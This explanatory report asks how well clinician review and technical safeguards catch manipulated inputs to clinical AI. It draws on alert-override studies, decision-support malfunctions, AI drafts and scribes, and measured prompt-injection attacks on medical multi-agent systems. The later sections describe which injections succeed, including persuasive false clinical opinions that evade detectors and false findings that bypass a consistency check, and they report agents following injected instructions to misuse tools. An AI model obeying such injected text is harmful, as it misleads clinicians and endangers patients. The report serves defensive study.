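A high override rate can reflect good or bad judgement. Suppose only five of 100 alerts concern a real danger. A doctor with perfect judgement would override the other 95, but a doctor who heeded five harmless alerts and dismissed all five real dangers would also have an override rate of 95%.

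Researchers judge whether clinicians were right to override each alert, usually by comparing the patient's chart with guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. The range was 63.4–100% for allergy alerts, 27–87.5% for kidney alerts, and 0–95% for drug interaction alerts. Raters within a study usually agreed closely, so the spread probably comes from differences in the alerts and in the studies' criteria.

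In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied a system whose owners had already removed many unhelpful warnings. Over three years it produced 24,849 drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, and clinicians accepted 40% of them. The team took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, picked eight overrides from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. Clinicians who override less often may do so more carefully, so the 68.2% figure may not apply to them.

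To override an alert, these clinicians had to select a reason. The most common was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. They gave this reason for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the charts showed that they did the monitoring in only 43 (35.5%).

More recent data suggest that some prescribers hardly read the alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed the 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large Alabama hospital saw in 2023, and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these overrides were probably reasonable, because only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and in 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before. But prescribers also overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions.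 Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipate a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default option.

Alert fatigue of this kind also makes a false record harder to discover. If someone added a false allergy to a patient's chart, the alert would be a natural place for a prescriber to notice it. The Alabama prescribers gave "Allergy information not correct" as the reason for 469 overrides, fewer than one in 200. If someone deleted a real allergy, no alert would appear.

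### Would clinicians heed a warning about a suspect input?

A hospital could have its software warn clinicians when a letter or scan appears to have been altered. The warning would compete for clinicians' attention with other alerts. Tampering is presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate detector might raise mostly false alarms, and clinicians would learn to dismiss its warnings.

Such a warning would also be harder to act on than an interaction alert. A prescriber who learns that two drugs interact can change one of them immediately, but a cardiologist warned about a suspicious referral letter has to ask the patient or call the family doctor. The monitoring figures from Slight and colleagues suggest that clinicians often say on the screen that they will check later and then don't.

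Poly and colleagues recommend that alerts explain why they have appeared, which could help. In the cardiology case, the alert could explain that the letter mentions a bleed on a blood thinner, but the medication list has never included a blood thinner. That would give the cardiologist something specific to ask about, unlike a general warning that the letter may be unreliable.

Software can also block clinicians from continuing. In the system Slight and colleagues studied, prescribers could not override the most serious interaction alerts and had to stop one of the drugs. Poly and colleagues say such hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides but that hospitals should use them judiciously. A hard stop on every suspicious letter would delay care for patients whose letters were genuine, and these would be most of the patients affected if most warnings were false.

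### Faults that went unnoticed for years

Clinicians can override an alert only if it appears. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, two of which had stopped alerts from appearing. As far as the team could tell, none of the four was deliberate.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Who found it, and how | Estimated effect |
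|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder to test thyroid function in many patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | November 2009 to February 2013 | A researcher, by chance, while demonstrating the software | 9,774 missing alerts |
| No reminder to test two-year-olds for lead | 850 days | The research team, by graphing how often each alert appeared | 176,708 missing alerts |
| Many reminders appeared for the wrong patients after a software upgrade | A few days | Many users, who reported it immediately | 859,182 extra alerts |
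| Reminder to prescribe drugs such as aspirin appeared for patients already taking them | 19 days | Users, who reported it almost immediately | 69,592 extra alerts |

An alert can appear several times for one patient, so far fewer patients were affected than these numbers suggest.

The thyroid fault began when the system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099 and nobody updated the rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients would not have triggered a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year anyway, so the number of alerts stayed the same for the first year. It then fell gradually as patients with the new code replaced those with the old one.

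The lead reminder stopped because someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child met them. Someone later removed the conditions, and the reminders resumed in 2011. The research team discovered the fault only afterward, when it graphed all 201 active alerts.

The team had difficulty finding out what had happened. Staff were supposed to record every change in a log, but it had no entry for either edit. A software fault had also made the automatic audit log unreliable, so the team had to restore old backup tapes and compare the rule before and after the edits. A hospital with records like these would also struggle to work out who had tampered with a rule, or when.

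Users quickly noticed both faults that produced extra alerts, including a suggested mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Nobody seems to have reported the missing reminders, even though clinicians saw two-year-olds throughout the 850 days. Clinicians who relied on the reminder had little to make them think of the test, much like the breast-screening readers when the AI left a cancer unmarked.

The team also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for clinical software at US healthcare organisations. Twenty-seven said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. Only nine had found any through ongoing testing, and only six by reviewing reports on alert performance. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their organisation could prevent or detect every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents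 were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't give a national rate.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later found the same patterns across organisations and record systems, often after software upgrades or changes to codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases involving how a drug enters the body, such as by mouth or through the skin. Some produced unnecessary alerts, and others prevented necessary ones. Some hospitals no longer rely only on complaints. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Mayo Clinic programme that searches for faulty alerts.

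Monitoring of this kind would catch only some manipulated inputs. The lead fault was visible on the graph because about 208 alerts a day were missing. A tampered guideline that changed the advice for hundreds of patients might leave a similar trace, but a deleted allergy in one patient's record would not.

### Drafted replies to patients

Clinicians have to do more with a draft than with an alert, because they must send it, change it or replace it. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 messages using drafts, four of which contained errors inserted for the test.

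The physicians missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* All but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages*. The summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that each error got past 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, but that they sent only 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. In many cases, therefore, a physician changed the draft but left the error in.

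The study was small, and the physicians were not treating real patients. It is still among the closest tests of how a doctor might handle a manipulated output, because the errors were deliberate and doctors now do the same task every day.

In live use, clinicians don't use most AI-drafted responses. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several pilots in US health systems. Clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one pilot and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. An overlapping review, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all the drafts they used.

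This may be much safer than the simulation, because a physician who ignores the draft and writes a reply from scratch will not pass on an error that appears only in the draft. But the pilots mostly measured use, editing and time, so they don't show how many errors reached patients. Clinicians also rejected drafts for reasons other than errors, such as an overly nice tone or too much emphasis on booking a visit. Those reasons would not lead them to reject a manipulated draft that was polite and relevant but wrong.

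Unused drafts also take time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed 11 months of software logs from 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, which added to what they had to review.

AI drafts have not reliably saved physicians time on replies. In a pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies were longer. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing a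 draft than they would writing a reply. If careful checking takes as long as writing, a busy physician can save time only by checking less carefully.

### Why review worked for dictated notes

Results from an older technology are more encouraging. In *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), a separate team from the two Zhou teams mentioned earlier. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, they examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it.

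| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are the share of notes with at least one error that could plausibly affect a patient's care. Transcriptionists made most of the improvement, cutting the number of clinically significant errors by 91% before doctors cut the remainder by about half. Halving the errors is a real benefit, but a hospital that had doctors review and sign notes without a transcriptionist should not expect a fall from 63.6% to 7.8%.

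The transcriptionists were well placed to catch errors. Correcting text was their job, and they could compare it with a recording of the doctor's dictation. They also had good reason to stay alert, because the software made an average of 38 errors of all kinds per note. Many were conspicuous, such as a patient "driving an Academy" instead of a Camry. The doctors had an advantage too, because they knew what they had meant to say when dictating, although half of them took about a day or more to sign the notes.

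Some errors still got past both checks. One doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The remaining instruction looked like a normal prescription.

The cardiologist with the altered referral letter did not write it and has no original to compare it with.

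### What clinicians change in AI scribes' notes

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* warns against applying evidence from older speech recognition directly to AI scribes. A dictation system converts a doctor's words into text, but a scribe interprets a conversation and can leave things out, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences. About 44% of the invented sentences could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

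Clinicians catch some of these errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a note in which the scribe advised a cardiology patient to continue chemotherapy, after the patient had talked about cancer treatment. The clinic noticed the line, which was plainly outside a cardiologist's role. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. One invented procedure is too little evidence to estimate a detection rate, but it shows that physicians can remove a plausible falsehood when they have an accurate account of the case.

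Clinicians vary widely in how thoroughly they check AI output. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Of those 141, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all their documentation, while 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. These figures are the doctors' own estimates, and the error rates include only errors they noticed.

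How many errors a review confirms can depend as much on the reviewer's instructions as on the notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes had produced from 142 consultations. As part of the audit, AI models checked suspected errors. When the team changed only the reviewing model's instructions, the share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. This result may not apply to clinicians, but a request to "review and sign" also leaves them to decide how strict to be.

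Several studies measure edits, which are easier to count than missed errors. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors reviewed 248 notes, adding a median of 50 words per note and deleting a median of zero. The drafts may have been accurate but incomplete. Adding text without deleting any would be a worrying habit if a draft contained a planted statement, because the doctor would have to delete or correct something that looked complete.

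Editing patterns differ between settings. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that, in an earlier analysis by the same authors, clinicians edited most notes before signing, and the final notes were slightly shorter than the drafts. They made the most changes to the assessment and plan, which records their own reasoning. A false past illness would usually appear in the history section, which seems to get less editing. Clinicians also edited for billing and legal reasons, so heavy editing does not necessarily mean that someone checked the facts.

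### How much time is there to check?

Few studies measure how long clinicians spend reviewing each draft. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a scribe's note. In the emergency department study, reading all 248 drafts would have taken an estimated 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. That estimate assumes an average reading speed, since the doctors were not timed, and it covers only reading.

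*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes the largest field study, in which Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. Adoption reduced documentation time by 16.0 minutes and total time in the record system by 13.4 minutes for every eight scheduled hours. Some of the time saved on documentation therefore seems to have gone into other work in the record system.

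Hospitals could use the saved time for more careful review, but they may schedule more appointments instead. *Beyond Time Saved*, a paper on how to evaluate these tools, cites a multisite study in which modest time savings came with a modest increase in weekly visits.

Reading a draft is also the quickest part of checking it. None of these studies timed the calls to patients or other doctors that could expose a false statement in a record. If each call took five minutes, three would use up nearly all of the 16 minutes a scribe saves in a day.

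## How much risk does a clinician's sign-off remove?

If clinicians catch half of the outputs that an attacker has altered, their sign-off removes half the risk, whether attacks are common or rare. The number of patients still at risk depends on how many attacks there are and how often they work. A simple calculation combines these quantities:

Altered outputs that get through = outputs reviewed × share with manipulated input × attack success rate × share the reviewer misses

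These are the three stages of the referral letter case, applied to many patients at once.

### A worked example

Suppose clinicians review a million AI outputs, and 1 in 10,000 is based on a manipulated input. Suppose also that 30% of manipulated inputs alter the output, and that clinicians catch half of the altered outputs. There would then be 100 manipulated inputs and 30 altered outputs, of which clinicians would catch 15 and miss 15.

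| Assumptions | Manipulated inputs | Altered outputs | Altered outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% attack success, 50% caught | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 30% attack success, 75% caught | 100 | 30 | 7.5 |
| 5% attack success, 50% caught | 100 | 5 | 2.5 |

The attack success rates are close to some that researchers have measured. In *The Model Knows Better*, attacks on one open model succeeded 28.7% of the time, and 4.1% after the team added a separate check on the claims in the record. The 50% detection rate matches the study by Choudhury and colleagues, in which participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

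Clinicians would have to catch about 92% of the altered outputs to reduce the figure from 15 to 2.5 through better review alone. That would be hard, since even the dermatologists who mostly ignored the AI abandoned a correct answer 14% of the time when its advice was wrong.

A more resistant model might not keep the number of altered outputs that get through at 2.5, though. Adding a sentence to a letter takes an attacker almost no effort, and if attackers responded to the lower success rate by making six times as many attempts, 15 altered outputs would get through again.

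### Twenty thousand false alarms

Reviewers also flag outputs that have nothing wrong with them. If they flagged 2% of the sound outputs in this example, they would raise about 20,000 false flags and 15 correct ones, so only about one flag in 1,300 would point to an altered output. Radiologists looking for rare fake X-rays would face the same problem, known as the base-rate problem.

At five minutes per flag, clinicians would spend nearly 1,700 hours following up, or about 110 hours for each altered output they caught. The 2% figure may also be too low. Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected about 16% of correct recommendations. At that rate, there would be 160,000 false flags here.

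Better detection hardly changes this. Clinicians who caught 75% of the altered outputs would correctly flag 22 or 23 of them, but would still raise the same 20,000 false flags. At the original detection rate, one flag in ten would be correct only if clinicians wrongly flagged no more than about one in 7,400 sound outputs.

The example leaves out accidental errors, which are much more common than tampering is likely to be. Reviewers would catch some of those errors, so review can be well worth the time even if it rarely finds an attack. Tampering would be easier to notice if one altered guideline had caused all 30 altered outputs, because the 15 correct flags would all concern the same drug.

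### Do people miss more when there is less to find?

The example assumes that clinicians catch half of the altered outputs, no matter how rarely they see one. Research on breast screening suggests that this assumption may be too optimistic.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital. They added the images slowly, over nine months, so that cancer was still present in only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half of them showed cancer.

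The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in routine clinical work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was higher in the laboratory, at 27% compared with 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, and only one radiologist saw each test image in the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patient is real.

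Laboratory experiments that varied only the number of targets have found a similar effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained a target, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. This seems to happen because people who seldom find a target stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. The paper also describes research in which wrong computer prompts impaired performance more when targets were rare.

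However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports an experiment in which Reed and colleagues told radiologists to expect more or fewer abnormal images. This changed how the radiologists searched but did not produce the expected change in their errors. Being told that abnormalities are rare may affect radiologists less than seldom seeing one for months.

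Research discussed in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* suggests that people also monitor automated systems less carefully when those systems rarely fail. In one experiment, people detected more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but still did worse than people working without it.

A hospital that tests its own reviewers could therefore underestimate how many errors they miss. If they missed 12% in a test with many seeded errors, the hospital would expect three or four of the 30 altered outputs to get past them. But if they missed 30% in routine work, as the radiologists did, nine would.

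Altered outputs would also be far rarer than the cancers in these studies. Thirty in a million is more than 300 times rarer than one in 100. A clinician who reviewed 50 outputs a day for 220 days a year would see an altered output about once every three years. None of these experiments tested a rate close to that. But clinicians also look for accidental errors, which they see more often, so rarity might matter less for an altered output that looks like an accidental error.

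Hospitals could add known errors to the workload to make errors seem more common, but this tends to increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this approach in a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%. If a similar exercise raised the detection rate in the worked example from 50% to 75% and the false-flag rate from 2% to 6%, clinicians would catch seven or eight more altered outputs but raise 40,000 more false flags.

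*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off between misses and false alarms in a field experiment with 290 people on a crowdsourcing platform. Participants looked for cancerous white blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images. They missed fewer when half of the images they received feedback on were cancerous, but again raised more false alarms. Results improved when the researchers asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, combined nine people's estimates for each image and corrected for their tendency to guess too low. The combined estimates missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, but a clinic would struggle to get nine opinions on every referral letter.

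### When a second check adds little

If a second reviewer also caught half of the altered outputs, and their misses were independent of the first reviewer's, they would catch half of the remaining 15. That would leave 7.5, the same as if a single reviewer caught 75%.

In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist read 99,013 breast screening examinations without seeing the first radiologist's decision. This increased the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, or between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Altered outputs are presumably much rarer than cancers, so a second reading would produce many more false alarms for each altered output it caught.

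The benefit can shrink if the second reviewer knows what the first one decided. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in England. When the first reader recalled a woman for more tests after her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ, perhaps because other readers settled disagreements. Cooper and colleagues also discuss a Dutch programme without that step, in which readers found 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible.

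Nurses often check each other's work before giving a drug. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two checks are often not independent, and that there is still too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors.

Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second does not help if both rely on the same altered source. Suppose 15 of the 30 altered outputs come from letters with an obvious contradiction, which every reviewer catches, and the other 15 come from letters that look genuine, which every reviewer misses. Each reviewer has a detection rate of 50%, but adding more reviewers catches nothing new. The false bleed in the cardiology letter could fool a second cardiologist as it did the first.

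Most real cases would fall between complete independence and complete overlap. The correlation *ρ* between two reviewers' misses is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the reviewers always miss the same outputs. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of altered outputs, the chance that both miss a given one is *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

| Correlation between two reviewers who each miss half | Both miss | Altered outputs that get through |
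|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 0.56 | 39% | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 |

The middle figure comes from AI models, not clinicians. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to a range of non-clinical prompts. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

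Hossain and colleagues also estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to, by dividing the number of judges *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. Those three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten smaller judges, made by giving five open models two different prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5. The estimate measures how much independent information the group provides, so it can't be used to predict how often a majority vote will be right.

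Using a more capable model as the second check may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

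Those models had clean questions, but *The Model Knows Better* tested what happens when every checker reads the same injected text. It used a medical system in which several AI agents can discuss a case. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, most of the agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about one in five records without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one. Under attack, the wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker had chosen.

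The result of a check can depend more on what the checker reads than on who does the checking. When a system had followed the injected text, the researchers asked the same model to judge that text against the patient's findings alone, and it rejected the text 84–89% of the time. However, these attacks added conclusions and instructions and left the findings intact. If an attack added a false finding, such as a history of bleeding, the model would probably treat it as evidence.

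Adding reviewers can lower the chance of catching an altered output if the hospital acts only when most of them object. If three independent reviewers each had a 40% chance of catching it, a majority would catch it only 35% of the time. Epping and colleagues found this effect among students looking for cancerous cells, which appeared in 10% of the images. Individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes among seven people missed even more.

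### What nobody has measured

No one knows how many clinical inputs are manipulated, how often attacks succeed in a working clinic, or how often clinicians miss the altered outputs. The number that gets through rises and falls in proportion to each of these quantities:

| Quantity | Assumed in the example | Lower and higher values | Altered outputs that get through, instead of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
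| Share of inputs manipulated | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million; 1 in 1,000 | 0.15; 150 |
| Attack success rate | 30% | 5%; 90% | 2.5; 45 |
| Share the reviewer misses | 50% | 10%; 90% | 3; 27 |

With all three lower values, one altered output would get through in every 200 million, compared with 810 in every million with all three higher values. That range is too wide to forecast how many patients an attacker will affect. The calculation is still useful for comparing safeguards, because halving the share that reviewers miss halves the total in either case.

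The attack success rate and the rate at which clinicians miss errors may also depend on each other. An attacker who chooses a subtle false claim over an absurd one may raise both. Multiplying the success rate from one study by the miss rate from another that used cruder errors would then underestimate the overall risk.

Nor has anyone measured how many of the outputs that get through would injure a patient.

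## What else can catch manipulated content before it affects care?

Hospitals can supplement clinician review with safeguards before and after the AI produces its output. In tests on exam questions, the best technical defence cut the attack success rate from 22–61% to 4–7%. It compares opinions in the record with the patient's findings, so it would miss a false finding such as the bleed in the cardiology letter. Fixed limits can prevent some harmful actions even after an attack has corrupted the model's output. Changes to clinician review have improved accuracy in several experiments, but none used manipulated inputs.

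### Filters on what the model reads

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not expect filters to solve prompt injection. Blocking known phrases is unlikely to work well, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to beware of any product whose maker claims it stops such attacks. A language model may be a poor choice, David C says, for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

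*The Model Knows Better*, an October 2026 study by Fardin Ahsan Sakib, Ziwei Zhu and Özlem Uzuner, measured how well seven existing defences work on medical questions. The team took 591 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and added a passage to each patient's record arguing for a wrong answer. Two of the eight kinds of passage used instructions to the model, and the other six used persuasion. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's correct answer to the wrong one in the passage.

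The results below are for MDAgents, a system that gives simple cases to one AI agent and complex cases to a team of agents that discuss them. The researchers ran it on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.

| Defence | Attack success with Qwen | Attack success with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Repeating the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
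| Marking the record as data | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detector) | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| PromptArmor (finds and deletes injected text) | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign (a Llama model trained to resist injection) | Not applicable | 54.7% |

A warning in the prompt helped Qwen somewhat but didn't help Llama. The two detectors did better, but they flag the whole record and the system then gives no answer, so a person would have to handle the case. PromptArmor did best. Meta-SecAlign barely reduced the attacks, and the system's accuracy on clean questions fell from 81.4% to 61.9% when it was used.

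The attacks that got past these defences read like ordinary clinical opinion. Sakib and colleagues examined the best existing defence against each kind of attack. These defences stopped both kinds of instruction, but a false report of expert agreement still succeeded 31% of the time with Qwen and 44% with Llama. PromptArmor flagged none of the false claims from MedMisBench or MPIB because it is designed to detect instructions, and those texts contain none.

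### Control over sources

Developers can also limit who can add text to the model's input. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested this on an application that writes medical reports, using invented patients and five commercial models. The original design built the model's input from data on the user's device, where any logged-in user with the right tools could change it. Attacks by this route succeeded 59% of the time. Building the input on the server instead closed this route completely, but someone who could write in the patient's record could still attack the system.

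A clinic could apply the same idea to the cardiology letter by fetching it directly from the family doctor's system. A provenance record might also show that someone added the sentence about the bleed after the doctor signed the letter. But provenance can't establish that a statement is true. If a patient lies to an intake chatbot, the record will show only that the statement came from the patient. Neither Kearns nor Sakib and colleagues measured how much provenance records help.

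### Why discussion among AI agents did not help much

A team of AI agents might offer a safeguard, because one agent can challenge another's reasoning. Sakib and colleagues compared single models with two multi-agent systems, MDAgents and MedAgents. In MedAgents, several specialist agents discuss every case until they agree.

With Qwen, attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time against the single model, 26.8% against MDAgents and 21.7% against MedAgents. With Llama, they succeeded more often against MDAgents (60.9%) than against the single model (52.2%). Discussion can correct an error when some agents have the right answer and can persuade or outvote the others, but here every agent had read the same injected passage.

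Earlier research on attacks against teams of agents usually corrupted one agent or the discussion itself, so the other agents still had clean information.

### Checking opinions against findings

The same models usually rejected the injected passage when the researchers asked them to judge it separately. Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this. It uses a distinction that doctors already make in their notes between findings (symptoms, examination results and test results) and judgments (diagnoses, recommendations and instructions). After the system has answered, the defence works as follows:

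1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding or a judgment.
2. A larger model decides whether any judgment in the record supports the system's answer or rules out an alternative. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model compares each judgment with the findings, without seeing the system's answer. It rejects judgments that the findings and medical knowledge don't support.
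4. The software deletes the rejected judgments, and the system answers again.

In one case, MDAgents correctly recommended the drug zidovudine for a newborn exposed to HIV. When the researchers added a false note, it recommended reassurance instead. The check rejected the false note but kept a true statement that a detectable viral load put the baby at high risk, and MDAgents again recommended the drug.

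The defence reduced attack success on MedQA to between 3.7% and 7.4% across all the systems. It worked about as well on MedMisBench, where attack success against MDAgents fell to about 5%, and on a model trained for medicine. It worked less well on MPIB, which uses free-text answers and where the share of harmful answers from MDAgents with Qwen fell from 26.5% to 14.1%.

The method depends on separating findings from judgments. When the researchers skipped that step and checked the passage against the whole record, the passage counted as evidence for itself, and the false report of expert agreement succeeded 33–40% of the time, compared with 10% under the full defence.

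### What the check misses, and what it costs

Sakib and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can't detect a false finding, such as an altered test result. Someone would have to catch that at the source of the data. The software would probably also label the false bleed in the cardiology letter as a finding, and so miss it.

Attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more often than in the headline results. Those who knew how it worked and tailored their text to it succeeded in 3–14% of cases. Those who could see each answer and rewrite their text up to five times succeeded in 27–35% of cases, still far below the 54–84% they achieved without the defence.

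The check can delete true opinions too. The researchers added a correct note to each MedQA record, which raised MDAgents' accuracy with Qwen from 89% to 98%, but only to 93% with the check running. On the hardest questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but only to 52% with the check. The model keeps only the opinions it can confirm, so it tends to discard expert advice on the questions where that advice would help most. It might discard a specialist's letter about a rare disease for the same reason.

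The extra computing costs about US$2 per 1,000 records. Mistakes on unaltered records may be a bigger problem. Accuracy on clean questions fell by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Over a million records, a fall of 0.2 points would mean 2,000 more wrong answers, while the worked example in the previous section had only 30 altered outputs to prevent. At that rate, if the check prevented a wrong answer in a quarter of manipulated records, it would prevent more errors than it caused only if more than about one record in 125 were manipulated.

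This estimate is rough because the fall in accuracy amounts to one or two exam questions, and because an error that an attacker chooses may do more harm than an average one. Still, a hospital might do better to run the check only on sources it has reason to distrust, or to show the clinician a doubtful opinion instead of deleting it.

All these tests used open models on exam questions and benchmarks. Real records are longer and spread over many notes, and the researchers caution that the defence may behave differently on them.

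### Limits that hold whatever the text says

Developers can also assume that an attack will sometimes fool the model, and then restrict what happens next. David C recommends safeguards that don't use a language model, and favours the rule that while a model is processing text from an outside party, it should have only that party's powers. Under this rule, a model reading a patient's message could request a prescription renewal, as the patient could, but not issue one. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It warned that AI agents could gain powers nobody meant to give them.

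Kearns's redesign included limits of this kind. It split the work among several agents, gave each one only the data it needed, and blocked any tool not on that agent's list. Kearns then ran the same 40 attacks on both designs with each of the five models, placing the injected text in the patient's record or in material the software retrieved.

| Attacker's goal | Success against original design | Success against redesign |
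|---|---|---|
| Make the model misuse a tool | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other content | 40.0% | 0% |
| Obtain data or hidden instructions | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis | 58.8% | 40.0% |

The redesign prevented seven attacks that had made a model misuse a tool. In six of them, the model still followed the attacker's instruction and tried to use the tool, but the software blocked it.

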